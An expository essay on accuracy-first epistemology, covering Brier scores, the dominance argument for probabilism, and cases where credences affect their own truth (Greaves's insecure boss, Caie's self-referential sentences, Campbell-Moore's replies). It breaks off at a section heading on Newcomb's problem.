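# Accuracy-First Epistemology When Beliefs Change What Is True

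## Credences, accuracy and the assumption that believing changes nothing

Accuracy-first epistemology is a programme in philosophy that explains the rules of rational belief by how they help make our beliefs accurate. Its adherents treat accuracy as the fundamental good that beliefs can have. They hold, for example, that our degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability because breaking this rule takes us further from the truth than we need to be. The programme's main argument for this rule assumes that what a person believes does not change the facts the belief is about, an assumption that is harmless in nearly all of life.

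The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in a study of choosing credences as a decision problem, devised a case in which believing does change something. Alice is up for promotion, and her boss is insecure and prefers to promote people who do not expect it. Alice cannot hide how confident she is. If her degree of belief that she will be promoted is x, on a scale from 0 to 1, her chance of promotion is 1 − x. At 90% confidence she has a 10% chance. If she notices this and lowers her confidence to 10%, her chance rises to 90%, and she is as badly wrong as before.

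### Scoring a degree of belief

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence. A credence of 1 in a proposition is certainty that it is true, 0 is certainty that it is false, and someone who is 70% sure of rain has credence 0.7 in rain. A set of credences is coherent if it obeys the probability axioms: logical truths get 1, contradictions get 0, and if two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of the credences in each. So credences in a proposition P and its negation, not-P, must add up to 1. Another consequence, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), is that nobody should be more confident that George Eliot wrote more than six novels than that she wrote more than five. Probabilism is the claim that rationality requires coherence.

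Older defences of probabilism appealed to practice, for instance by showing that people with incoherent credences will accept bets on which they are sure to lose money. A defence from accuracy needs a measure of how far credences are from the truth. The usual measure is the Brier score, which goes back to Brier's work of 1950. It is the sum of the squared differences between each credence and the truth value of its proposition, where a truth counts as 1 and a falsehood as 0. A lower score means greater accuracy. Some writers divide the sum by the number of propositions, which changes the scores but not the ranking of two sets of credences in the same propositions.

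Squaring the difference matters because it gives people a reason to announce their real credence. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, take someone whose real credence in an event is 0.6 and who wonders what number to announce. If she announces 0.6, she expects a penalty of 0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24. If she announces 0.65, she expects a slightly larger penalty of 0.2425. In general, for credence p and announcement x, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (x − p)², which is smallest only when x = p. If the penalty were the absolute difference instead, she would expect 0.48 from announcing 0.6 and 0.47 from announcing 0.65, and her expected penalty would keep falling until she announced 1.

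A score is strictly proper if, when outcomes do not depend on the report, every coherent forecaster expects to do better by reporting her own probabilities than by reporting any others. The Brier score is strictly proper, and so is the logarithmic score, whose penalty is minus the logarithm of the credence given to whatever turned out to be the case. Unlike the Brier score, the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a person who was certain of a falsehood.

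### The dominance theorem

In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce argued that incoherent credences are less accurate than some coherent alternative, however the facts turn out. One set of credences dominates another if it is more accurate in every possible world, where a world is a complete assignment of true or false to the relevant propositions. Take a person with credence 0.6 in P and 0.6 in not-P. If P is true, her inaccuracy, measured by the Brier score, is (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If P is false, the two terms swap and the total is the same. A person with 0.5 in each scores 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 either way. So the incoherent person can know, before learning anything about P, that a coherent alternative is more accurate.

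Too little confidence is just as bad for accuracy as too much. Joyce and Weatherson (2019), in *Accuracy and the Imps*, describe a forecaster, Bojan, who finds the evidence about next week's rain patchy and so has credence 0.4 in rain and 0.4 in no rain. His averaged Brier score is 0.26 whether or not it rains. With credence 0.5 in each, it would be 0.25, which is better because lower scores mean greater accuracy.

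Predd and colleagues proved the general result for any continuous, strictly proper score that adds up over propositions. It has two halves:

- For every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is less inaccurate in every possible world.
- For a coherent set of credences, no other set does at least as well in every possible world.

Bruno de Finetti had shown the link between coherence and dominance for the Brier score decades earlier. The argument for probabilism needs to show both that incoherent credences are dominated and that coherent ones are not, because if coherent credences could also be dominated, being dominated would not count specially against incoherent ones. In *Accuracy and Coherence* (2009), Joyce conceded that the 1998 article had not adequately defended the claim about coherent credences, and that some of its conditions on a measure of accuracy were stronger than necessary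 and not well justified. The mathematics has since become more secure. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) restates the result of Predd and colleagues for additive scores, and the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy requires only continuity and strict propriety.

For two propositions, the proof needs only school geometry. Credences in P and not-P can be plotted as points in a square, with the credence in P along one side and the credence in not-P along the other. The two possible worlds are opposite corners, (1, 0) where P is true and (0, 1) where it is false, and the coherent credences are the points on the diagonal joining them. The Brier score is the squared distance from a point to the corner that represents the truth. By Pythagoras, the perpendicular from any point off the diagonal meets the diagonal at a point closer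 to both corners. For example, the perpendicular from (0.6, 0.6) meets it at (0.5, 0.5) and has a squared length of 0.02, so the Brier score falls from 0.52 to 0.50 in both worlds. Two points on the diagonal cannot dominate each other, because moving towards one corner means moving away from the other. With more propositions, the diagonal becomes a higher-dimensional figure whose corners are the possible worlds, and for other scores a different measure of divergence replaces squared distance, but the construction is the same.

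### Comparing credences in one world

Getting from the theorem to probabilism takes a further principle, one borrowed from the theory of practical choice: do not take an option if some alternative is better in every possible state of the world. (Careful versions add that nothing must dominate the alternative in its turn.)

In practical decisions, that principle is well known to apply only when the choice does not affect the outcome. Suppose a student reasons that, whether she passes or fails tomorrow's exam, she would rather have spent tonight at the cinema, and so she should not revise. Her mistake is to treat the result as fixed when revising affects whether she passes.

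The accuracy argument holds the world fixed in the same way. When one set of credences scores better at a world, Joyce writes, "it would be better in that world to hold the first set". Suppose someone has credence 0.8 in P and 0.1 in not-P. The foot of the perpendicular is 0.85 and 0.15. If P is true the two scores are 0.05 and 0.045, and if P is false they are 1.45 and 1.445. The coherent pair wins both comparisons by 0.005. But suppose that P is true as things stand and that moving to the coherent pair would make it false. Then the move would take her from 0.05 to 1.445, a comparison that plays no part in the definition of dominance. (With 0.6 and 0.6 against 0.5 and 0.5 the problem does not show, since neither pair's score depends on which world is actual.)

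The hidden assumption is that adopting a set of credences does not affect which world is actual. Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, state it as a condition, Ind, that the probabilities of states are independent of the acts chosen, and they report that early accuracy arguments presupposed it. When the assumption fails, the theorem remains true, but the inference from "dominated" to "irrational" loses its support.

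Joyce compared credences inside a single world because he meant scores as tools for a third party to assess opinions, and because he held that believing is not an action. The analogy with the student may therefore not carry over. If he is right, dominance can still count against credences that influence their own truth, though whether it does depends partly on the kind of influence.

### Three kinds of dependence

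Alice's confidence causally affects whether she is promoted, because it shows in her manner and her boss reacts to it. If she had been less confident, her chance of promotion would have been higher.

A credence can also be evidence about its own truth without affecting it. For example, an infection might cause a feeling of well-being as an early symptom, making infected people very sure that they are healthy. A person's high credence in her own health is then a sign that she is ill, but lowering it would not cure her, because her confidence is an effect of the infection. Konek and Levinstein separate evidence from causal influence by distinguishing two ways of supposing something. If Oswald did not kill Kennedy, then someone else almost certainly did, but if Oswald had not killed Kennedy, then probably nobody else would have. The first kind of supposition tracks evidence, and the second tracks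 causes. Learning that the infected person is confident should raise our estimate of the probability that she is ill, while supposing that she had been less confident should not change that estimate.

The dependence is constitutive when the credence is itself the fact that makes the proposition true or false. Let Q be the proposition "Alice's credence in Q is below 1/2". If her credence in Q is 0.3, then Q is true, and if it is 0.8, then Q is false, without anyone having to react or any time having to pass. Michael Caie's argument that incoherent credences can be rational depends on a proposition of this sort.

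### Response functions and fixed points

A single curve, the response function f, can describe both causal and constitutive dependence. It gives the chance f(x) that a proposition is true when the credence in it is x. Plotting people's health against their confidence in the infection example would produce a similar-looking curve, but changing one's confidence would not change one's health. A fixed point is a credence x that equals the chance it produces, so f(x) = x.

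With the insecure boss, if Alice's credence is x, her chance is f(x) = 1 − x. The two are equal only at x = 1/2. At any other credence, she can work out that she is wrong, but adopting the chance she calculates does not help. From 0.9 she moves to 0.1, then back to 0.9, and so on without end.

A milder boss still dislikes confidence but gives a fully confident Alice a 1/2 chance of success, so that f(x) = 1 − x/2. The fixed point is now 2/3. If Alice starts at 0.9 and repeatedly sets her credence to the chance it gives her, she moves to 0.55, 0.725, 0.6375 and 0.68125, halving her distance from 2/3 at each step. If a boss rewards confidence exactly in proportion, f(x) = x and every credence is a fixed point. Any credence Alice has will then match her chance of success, so she can't use matching to choose between credences.

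A continuous response function f on the interval from 0 to 1 always has at least one fixed point, where f(x) = x. Since f(x) is a chance, it lies between 0 and 1, so the gap f(x) − x is at least 0 when x = 0 and at most 0 when x = 1. The gap is continuous, so by the intermediate value theorem it must equal 0 for some x, which is a fixed point. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, put the same argument in terms of a pencil. A line drawn from the left edge of a square to the right edge, without leaving the square or lifting the pencil, must touch the diagonal that runs from the bottom left corner to the top right.

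If the chance jumps as the credence varies, there may be no fixed point, meaning no credence that equals the chance it produces. In a case called Threshold Promotion, the boss promotes Alice exactly if her credence that she will be promoted is below 1/2. The chance is therefore 1 for credences below 1/2 and 0 for credences of 1/2 or more. No credence below 1/2 equals 1, and no credence of 1/2 or more equals 0, so there is no fixed point. The curve jumps from above the diagonal, where chance equals credence, to below it without crossing. Some jumps still leave a fixed point. If the chance fell only from 1 to 0.7 at the threshold, a credence of 0.7 would match it.

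### The election forecasts of 1954

Economists reasoned this way long before philosophers applied the idea to credences. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting must fail, because a forecast with enough authority changes the behaviour it describes. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *Reflexive Prediction*, later recalled the regress behind his pessimism. The forecaster corrects the forecast to allow for the public's reaction, but the public then reacts to the corrected forecast and makes it wrong too. Alice faces the same regress when her credence swings between 0.9 and 0.1.

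The answer came in two papers from 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied market prices. Herbert Simon studied published election forecasts, which can draw voters to the expected winner (a bandwagon effect) or to the expected loser (an underdog effect). Simon had learned of the problem from Friedrich Hayek, according to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025). Both papers replaced the endless correction with a single equation, R(P) = P, where R(P) is the outcome that follows when a forecaster publishes the prediction P. The equation has a solution if the outcome is bounded and responds continuously to the forecast. The intermediate value theorem proves this for one quantity, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem proves it for several.

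*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models an election in which a near-certain forecast keeps the favourite's supporters at home. Suppose the favourite would win with chance 0.8 if nobody published a forecast. After a published forecast x, the chance becomes a weighted average of 0.5 and 0.8, with weight 4(x − 0.5)² on the 0.5. Publishing the private estimate of 0.8 lowers the chance to about 0.69, while publishing 0.69 makes it about 0.76. A forecast of about 0.73 equals the chance that results from publishing it, and a pollster who knows the formula can solve for it directly.

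Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that to find a correct public prediction, the forecaster must know the whole function R, including how far the public will believe the forecast. This is hard to know, so a correct prediction may exist that no forecaster ever finds. Continuity is also an idealisation, because votes come in whole numbers and vote shares therefore move in steps, though the steps are tiny in a large electorate. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied markets under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

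## Caie's case for rationally incoherent credences

When no credence matches the chance it produces, a person can still try to be as accurate as her situation allows. Michael Caie argued in *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013) that this sometimes means breaking the probability axioms. The person in his example can correctly work out how accurate each pair of credences would make her, and the most accurate pair is incoherent.

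Caie's example works like the proposition Q about Alice's credence. Let P be the sentence "Annie's credence in P is not at least 1/2". P resembles the liar sentence ("this sentence is not true") but leads to no contradiction, because P is true if Annie's credence in it is below 1/2 and false if her credence is 1/2 or higher.

Anyone who distrusts self-reference can instead use Threshold Promotion, which Catrin Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-Referential Probability*, adapted from Greaves's case of the insecure boss. Here P is "Alice will be promoted", and the boss promotes Alice exactly when her credence in P is below 1/2, so the arithmetic is the same as for Annie's sentence.

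### The most accurate credences available

Suppose Alice has credence x in P and credence y in not-P, and her inaccuracy is the summed Brier score.

- If x is below 1/2, P is true and her score is (1 − x)² + y². The best choice of y is 0, which leaves (1 − x)². Since x is below 1/2, this is always more than 0.25.
- If x is 1/2 or more, P is false and her score is x² + (1 − y)². The best choice of y is 1, and the best choice of x is 1/2, the lowest value in this range. The score is then exactly 0.25.

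So the least inaccurate credences are 1/2 in P and 1 in not-P, which are incoherent because they add up to 1.5. If Alice keeps her credences coherent, y equals 1 − x, and her score is 2(1 − x)² when x is below 1/2 and 2x² otherwise. Her best coherent option is 1/2 in each, which scores 0.50.

Incoherence helps because the boss reacts only to Alice's credence in P. Her credence in not-P affects nothing, so she can set it to match the truth. Her credence in P is harder to set. At 1/2 she will not get the promotion, so a lower credence would be more accurate if the truth stayed fixed, but lowering it at all gets her promoted. Coherence requires the two credences to sum to 1, which makes her wrong by at least 1/2 about both P and not-P.

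The result also holds for other measures of error, provided they depend only on how far each credence is from the truth and always improve as a credence gets closer. Whatever credences Alice has, she is off by at least 1/2 about P. With (1/2, 1) she is off by exactly 1/2 about P and by nothing about not-P, so no other pair can do better. Campbell-Moore credits this more general result to unpublished work by Caie.

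Which credences are best depends on what happens at exactly 1/2. Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, restates Caie's argument with a yoga student who will manage a handstand if and only if her credence that she will is 1/2 or less. A credence of 1/2 makes the proposition true, so the best pair is 1/2 in the handstand and 0 in its negation. The student's credences therefore add up to less than 1, whereas Alice's added up to more than 1. The difference is smaller than it looks, because Alice could already get close to 0.25 with credences that add up to less than 1. Credences of 0.49 and 0, for example, would get her promoted and score 0.2601.

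### Where the dominance argument breaks

The dominance theorem still applies to Alice's credences. The perpendicular from (1/2, 1) to the diagonal of coherent credences meets it at (0.25, 0.75).

| Credences in P and not-P | Score if P is true | Score if P is false | What adopting them makes P | Score if adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1/2, 1) | 1.25 | 0.25 | false | 0.25 |
| (0.25, 0.75) | 1.125 | 0.125 | true | 1.125 |
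| (1/2, 1/2) | 0.50 | 0.50 | false | 0.50 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 0 | true | 2 |

The credences (0.25, 0.75) score better by 0.125 whether P is true or false. But if Alice adopts them, her credence in P falls below 1/2, the boss promotes her, and her score worsens from 0.25 to 1.125. To score 0.125, she would need to have credence 0.25 in P and not get the promotion, which the boss's rule excludes. As Carr puts it, the coherent rival dominates only if Alice does not adopt it.

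A different coherent rival would not help. A pair (x, 1 − x) dominates (1/2, 1) only if 2(1 − x)² is less than 1.25 and 2x² is less than 0.25, so x must be between about 0.21 and 0.35. Any credence in that range gets Alice promoted, so her score would be above 0.83.

Caie proposes treating the choice of credences like any other choice and judging each option by how it would turn out if taken. In Threshold Promotion, Alice knows in advance that (1/2, 1) will score 0.25 and that any coherent credences will score at least 0.50. If credences are rational because they serve accuracy, it is hard to see how an accuracy-first philosopher could justify telling her to choose the less accurate ones. Calling her incoherent credences irrational would require appealing to something besides accuracy, which the programme set out to avoid.

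The argument assumes that (1/2, 1) is a state a person can be in. In *Instrumental Justification of Epistemic Coherence Requirements*, Phillips (2015) considers a range of cases in which incoherence seems to serve epistemic goals and argues that they depend on contentious assumptions about which states are possible. Threshold Promotion may be such a case. Alice is supposed to be certain that she will not get the promotion and also half confident that she will, and the boss is supposed to respond only to the half confidence. If he judges by her manner, it is unclear why her certainty of failure would not show too. Annie's sentence avoids this difficulty because it refers to one of her credences, which nobody has to detect. Someone could still doubt that a person who is certain of not-P really has credence 1/2 in P, but that doubt depends on what credences are, which cannot be settled by comparing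 scores.

### Knowing one's own credences

Caie also argues for rational incoherence without using scores. The argument assumes that a rational person may be perfectly introspective, meaning that if her credence in a proposition is at least 1/2, she is certain that it is, and if it is below 1/2, she is certain of that. Annie also understands P, so she is certain of the biconditional that P is true if and only if her credence in P is below 1/2.

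Suppose Annie is coherent as well. If her credence in P is at least 1/2, she is certain that it is. She must then be certain that P is false, so coherence requires her credence in P to be 0. If her credence in P is below 1/2, she is certain of that. She must then be certain that P is true, so her credence in P has to be 1. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so a coherent Annie who understands P must be unsure or mistaken about how confident she is in P.

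A probabilist can reply that people are often unsure how confident they are, and that rationality can hardly require them to be sure. But Caie's argument needs only the premise that rationality permits perfect self-knowledge, and coherence would forbid such knowledge to anyone with a credence in P. It is odd for a rule of rationality to forbid self-knowledge, though some may find incoherent credences odder.

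The accuracy argument relies on introspection in a different way. The score of (1/2, 1) is 0.25 whether or not Annie knows she has those credences. But if she knows, she can tell that P is false, so her certainty in not-P is sensible and not just lucky. Campbell-Moore therefore assumes that Annie knows her own credences, and scores her only on sentences whose truth those credences settle, to exclude ordinary uncertainty about the world.

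### The calibration argument

Caie made the same complaint about another defence of probabilism. Bas van Fraassen (1983), in *Calibration*, had tried to justify the probability axioms by appealing to how credences match frequencies. Someone is calibrated if the things she believes to a given degree are true about that often. Anna Mahtani (2014), in *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'*, illustrates this with a pack of cards. If a person has credence 1/4, for each card, that it is a diamond, she is calibrated, because 13 of the 52 cards are diamonds.

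A person who has an opinion about only one card cannot be calibrated in this sense unless she is certain and right, since the frequency of truths among her opinions must be 0 or 1. Van Fraassen therefore requires only that it be possible to add further propositions of the same kind, with the same credence in each, until the frequency comes as close as desired to the credence. A credence of 1/4 about one card passes this test, because adding the other 51 cards would make it calibrated. Credences are irrational if one can tell without checking the facts that they fail the test, and van Fraassen showed that anyone who avoids such credences obeys the probability axioms.

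In *Calibration and Probabilism* (2014), Caie applied the test to Annie's sentence. To be of the same kind as P, a sentence must be true exactly when Annie's credence in it is below 1/2, and she must have the same credence in it as in P. If that credence is 0.3, all the added sentences are true, and the frequency of truths is 1. If it is 0.7, they are all false, and the frequency is 0. However many sentences she adds, the frequency stays at least 1/2 away from her credence.

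So Annie fails the test whatever her credence in P, even if her credences are coherent. Caie argues that she can't escape the problem by having no credence in P. She also fails the test if she has any credence above 0 in the statement that P is true exactly if her credence in P is not at least 1/2. Yet she ought to be certain of that statement, since it only spells out what P says.

In a comment on Mahtani's post, Caie argued that a principle that makes Annie irrational whatever credence she has conflicts with the idea that people are obliged to do only what they can. He concluded that someone who thinks credences aim to match frequencies should say that, where a match is impossible, a person ought to come as close as possible. Sometimes the closest credences are incoherent, as in Annie's case. The smallest possible gap between her credence in P and the frequency is 1/2, which occurs when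 her credence is 1/2. All the sentences are then false and their negations true, so her credence in not-P can match its frequency by being 1, which again gives (1/2, 1).

Mahtani suggested a way to rescue van Fraassen's argument. Annie's credences could belong to a calibrated set, as long as that set was not Annie's. If someone else had credence 0.3 in P and in similar sentences about Annie, some of those sentences might well be false, because that person's credences would not affect them. So we could ask whether a set of credences could be calibrated in principle, regardless of who holds it. Caie agreed that this was the best way to rescue the argument, and that it would also rescue Joyce's argument from accuracy. But he questioned why anyone should care about this test. If calibration or accuracy is a goal, what seems to matter is how calibrated or accurate the credences would be if the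 person had them. If it is not a goal, he was not sure what else would give the test its authority. He called his reply "far from decisive".

Caie supported this claim with Moore's paradox. "It is raining and I do not believe that it is raining" could be true, yet it would be irrational for me to believe it, apparently because it would be false if I believed it. So the effect of holding a belief seems to bear on whether the belief is rational. Mahtani would rather judge a set of beliefs only by whether its contents are consistent, but that standard does not easily explain what is wrong with the Moorean belief. However, the example shows only that a belief can be irrational because of what follows from holding it, not that incoherent credences can be rational for the same kind of reason, since a person can avoid the Moorean belief without losing anything.

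### What else the rule would require

Caie's rule tells people to have whichever credences would be least inaccurate if they had them. Campbell-Moore replied to Caie in 2015 and expanded the reply in her thesis. She agrees with him about what the rule implies for P, but objects that it has much stranger consequences than the credences (1/2, 1).

One is that it can call for negative credences. Let N be the sentence "Annie's credence in N is more than −1/4 and less than 1/2". Suppose that a credence can be any number, and that we score only Annie's credence x in N.

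- If x is between −1/4 and 1/2, N is true and the score is (1 − x)². Since x is below 1/2, this is more than 0.25.
- If x is 1/2 or more, N is false and the score is x², which is at least 0.25.
- If x is −1/4 or less, N is again false and the score is again x². At −1/4, this is only 0.0625.

The least inaccurate credence in N is therefore −1/4. It is hard to say what having such a credence would mean. For ordinary propositions, accuracy alone rules out negative credences, because moving from −1/4 to 0 brings a credence closer to both 0 and 1. Under Caie's rule this explanation fails, because moving from −1/4 to 0 makes N true. Caie's defenders could stipulate that credences lie between 0 and 1, but probabilists may then ask why they cannot stipulate coherence.

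The rule can also require different credences in sentences that are obviously equivalent, a result that Campbell-Moore credits to Benja Fallenstein. Take P and the longer sentence "P, or it is both raining and not raining". The second half cannot be true, so the two sentences always have the same truth value. But only the credence in P affects that truth value. Annie's best option is credence 1/2 in P, which makes both sentences false, and credence 0 in the longer one. The case cannot arise if credences attach to propositions instead of sentences, and equivalent sentences express one proposition. But Caie's rule gives no reason to see credences that way, which is a difficulty for it.

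Caie used the clash between coherence and introspection as a reason to give up coherence. Perhaps the most awkward result for him is that his own rule clashes with introspection too. Let R be the sentence "Annie's credence in R is at most 1/2", and score her on R alone. Her best credence is exactly 1/2, which makes R true and scores 0.25. A lower credence would be further from the truth, and a higher one would make R false and score more than 0.25. When her credence is 1/2, introspection requires her to be certain that it is at most 1/2. But that claim is R itself, in which her credence is only 1/2.

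Campbell-Moore also proved, more generally, that for almost any pair of credences, a rich enough language contains a sentence for which the rule requires them. For instance, let S be true exactly if Annie's credences in S and not-S are 0.9 and 0.4, or are further than that from (1, 0), the credences that would be perfectly accurate if S were true. With credences of 0.9 and 0.4, S is true and Annie scores 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17. With any other credences at least as close to (1, 0), S is false and she scores above 1. With credences further away, S is true and she scores more than 0.17. So the rule requires 0.9 and 0.4. With the Brier score, a similar sentence exists for every pair that would score less than 0.50 in one of the two worlds. No interesting constraint, even one looser than the probability axioms, therefore holds for all the credences the rule can require.

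A defender of Caie can answer that strange situations make strange choices sensible. If a billionaire pays people to wear odd shoes, wearing them is sensible, and this doesn't count against the rule of choosing the best outcome. I think this answer has some force against the complaint that the required credences look odd, but less against the complaint about introspection, because there Caie relied on the principle that his rule gives up.

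Which credences the rule favours also depends on how inaccuracy is measured. Campbell-Moore describes a sentence D that is true exactly if Annie's credence in D is at most 0.5, or is at most 0.6 while her credence in not-D is at least 0.2. The candidates for least inaccurate are credences in D and not-D of (0.5, 0) and (0.6, 0.2), both of which make D true. Under the Brier score, the second pair is less inaccurate, scoring 0.20 against 0.25 for the first. If inaccuracy is the plain difference between credence and truth, the first pair is less inaccurate, scoring 0.5 against 0.6.

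The logarithmic score also ranks the two pairs differently from the Brier score, and unlike the plain difference, it is strictly proper, so it can't be dismissed as an improper score. Applied to each proposition and summed, it gives the first pair about 0.69 and the second about 0.73, so the first pair does better. (Her theorem groups the logarithmic score with the Brier score, but these sums put it on the other side.) In the ordinary argument for probabilism, all continuous, strictly proper scores that add up over propositions support the same rule, so nobody has to choose among them. Caie's defenders would have to choose, or else accept that what is rational for Annie depends on which measure she happens to favour.

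Campbell-Moore concludes that Annie should judge possible credences by how accurate they look from her current credences, which is close to Konek and Levinstein's proposal.

### Bets that lose for certain

The same sentence also poses a problem for the older defence of probabilism, which relies on betting. A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person considers fair but that together are certain to lose her money. In ordinary cases, a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against someone if and only if her credences are incoherent. This assumes that she treats her credence as a fair price. If her credence in rain is 0.7, for example, she will pay up to 70p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and will sell such a ticket for 70p or more.

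Suppose Alice does this with tickets that pay £1 if she gets the promotion. If her credence is 0.6, she buys a ticket for 60p, the boss does not promote her, and she loses 60p. If her credence is 0.3, the bookmaker buys a ticket from her for 30p, the boss promotes her, and she pays out £1, for a net loss of 70p. In general, if her credence is x, she loses £x when x is 1/2 or more and £(1 − x) when it is less, so she always loses at least 50p, even if her credences are coherent.

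Campbell-Moore proved that this holds for every sentence that is false if a person is certain of it and true if she is certain of its negation. She is safe from losing on any ticket only if her credences exactly equal the truth values, because a bookmaker can win any difference between them. That is impossible with such a sentence, since being certain either way makes her wrong. By contrast, if a sentence is true exactly when her credence in it is at least 1/2, she can be certain of it and be right, so a bookmaker can't win money from her.

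Caie suggested that a person who cannot avoid a loss might at least try to make it small, although he does not think Dutch book arguments have any authority over what we should believe. The best credences for separate tickets on P and not-P are again (1/2, 1). Alice loses 50p on P and nothing on not-P, whereas with 1/2 in each she could lose 50p on either. But if the bookmaker sells her both tickets together, (1/2, 1) looks worse. She pays £1.50 for a pair that is certain to pay £1, while with any coherent credences she would pay £1 and break even. Campbell-Moore shows that no credences keep the loss as low as possible both on each ticket and on the pair.

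She considers minimising the average loss on single £1 tickets instead. This is the same as Caie's accuracy rule with inaccuracy measured by the plain difference between credence and truth, so it brings back the negative credences and the failures of introspection. It can also conflict with his rule when inaccuracy is measured by the Brier score. For the sentence D, the average loss is lowest at (0.5, 0) and the Brier score is lowest at (0.6, 0.2), so nobody can follow both rules.

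She herself advises Alice not to bet at her credences. Philosophers had already argued that credences and betting prices can differ, for example when the bookmaker knows more than the customer, or when the size of a bet is a clue to whether the proposition is true. In this case they differ because Alice knows her credence and can work out what it will lead to. If her credence in P is 0.3, she knows that the boss will promote her, and a ticket on P is worth £1 to her. If it is 0.6, the ticket is worth nothing. She cannot lose at those prices, because the boss responds to her credence and not to the price she quotes.

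Anyone who defines a credence as a willingness to bet cannot accept this advice. Oddly, it also leaves Alice with a credence of 0.3 that she will be promoted, even though she knows enough to pay almost £1 for a ticket on her promotion. If she raises her credence to match the price, the boss changes his mind and the ticket becomes worthless, so Campbell-Moore suggests that she should perhaps accept the gap. Even this works only while credences and prices are separate. If a sentence is true exactly if Alice's fair price for a £1 ticket on it is below 50p, she has no separate price to use instead, and she must again work out how to lose least.

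## Greaves: choosing credences as a decision problem

Caie's rule can require incoherent credences, but a similar difficulty arises even for people who obey the probability axioms. Hilary Greaves's *Epistemic Decision Theory*, also from 2013, considers only coherent credences and asks which of them a person should choose when the choice affects the truth or is evidence about it. In her hardest case, a woman makes herself most accurate overall by becoming certain that a child standing in front of her is not there.

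According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory of practical choice starts with states of the world (rain or no rain), actions (taking an umbrella or leaving it at home) and a number for how good each action would be in each state. The accuracy programme keeps the states but replaces actions with credences and practical value with accuracy. Greaves, like Caie, literally treats adopting a set of credences as an act, and values the act by how accurate those credences would be once the person had them. We can ask which credences would serve someone best even if she can't acquire them, so this approach doesn't require that people can believe things at will.

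### The five cases

Greaves tries out this idea on five cases:

- Promotion is the case of the insecure boss. If Alice's credence that she will be promoted is x, her chance of promotion is 1 − x.
- In Leap, Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and confidence helps him. If his credence that he will succeed is x, his chance of success is x.
- In Arrogance, a man wonders whether he is arrogant. He thinks arrogant people seldom recognise it, so if he ends up with credence x that he is arrogant, he takes that as evidence that the probability is 1 − x. He does not think that his opinion of himself alters his character.
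- In Embezzlement, Charlie has conclusive evidence that a colleague has stolen money. The colleague is very good at predicting Charlie's opinions and has had access to some files that Charlie has now read. If he predicted that her credence in his guilt would be x, there is a chance x that he scrambled the files, leaving each statement in them as likely to be false as true. If he left them alone, every statement is true.
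- In Imps, Emily sees a child playing on the grass. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten will come out to play with chance 1 − x/2.

The credence causally affects the facts in Promotion, Leap and Imps. In Arrogance and Embezzlement it is only evidence about them, because the man's character and the state of Charlie's files are already settled.

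### Three formulas for expected accuracy

Let p be a person's present credences and q be credences she might adopt. A state s settles every proposition we score her on, and U(s, q) is the accuracy of q in s. We can use minus the Brier score for U, so that higher is better.

The simplest formula for the expected accuracy of q is Σ p(s) · U(s, q), which multiplies the accuracy of q in each state by the present probability of that state and adds up the results. With a strictly proper score, a coherent person always maximizes this sum by keeping the credences she has, even when she knows that keeping them will make them wrong. Greaves also objects that the option the formula ranks highest depends on how we divide up the states. For the student choosing between revision and the cinema, if the states are "pass" and "fail", the cinema looks better in both. If they are "she will pass only if she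 revises" and "revising will make no difference", revision looks better in the first.

The evidential theory replaces p(s) with the probability of s given that she adopts q:

Σ p(s | q) · U(s, q)

Here p(s | q) reflects everything her adopting q would indicate about the world, whether or not it would change anything.

The causal theory counts only what adopting q would bring about:

Σ p(K) · U(K, q)

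Each K is a hypothesis about how the facts depend on her choice, such as "the boss promotes people by this rule" or "the files are already scrambled". U(K, q) is the accuracy she can expect from adopting q if K is true. She can't influence which K is true, so the weights p(K) are the same for every q.

The deliberational theory is a refinement of the causal one. When a person leans towards a choice, her leaning may itself be evidence about which K is true. She should then update her credences in the hypotheses, work out the causal formula again, and carry on until nothing pulls her away from the option she has reached. In the simplest case, she can settle on q if, for every alternative r,

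Σ p(K | q) · U(K, q) ≥ Σ p(K | q) · U(K, r)

In words, once she takes into account that she is going to adopt q, no other credences look more accurate to her.

The table gives the verdicts of the three theories. It assumes that Charlie's colleague predicts perfectly and that the files contain ten statements.

| Case | Evidential | Causal | Deliberational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
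| Leap | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Arrogance | 1/2 | his present credence, whatever it is | 1/2 |
| Embezzlement | 0 in guilt, 1 in each statement | 1 in guilt, her present credence in each statement | 1 in guilt, 1/2 in each statement |
| Imps | 0 in the visible child, 1 in each of the others | the same | the same |

The theories agree about Promotion and Leap because the person knows exactly how her credence will affect her chances. If Alice adopts credence y, her expected Brier score for the promotion is (1 − y)³ + y³, which is lowest at y = 1/2, where it is 0.25. That credence also equals her chance of promotion, so the theories have little reason to disagree about it.

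Leap is less clear. If Bob's credence that he will clear the chasm is y, his chance of success is also y. His expected score, where lower is better, is y(1 − y), which is 0.25 at y = 1/2 and 0 at either end. On all three theories, he should therefore be certain, but certainty that he will clear the chasm and certainty that he will fall into it are equally good, because his survival doesn't affect the score. Greaves is torn about whether an intermediate credence would be irrational.

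### Charlie's files and Newcomb's problem

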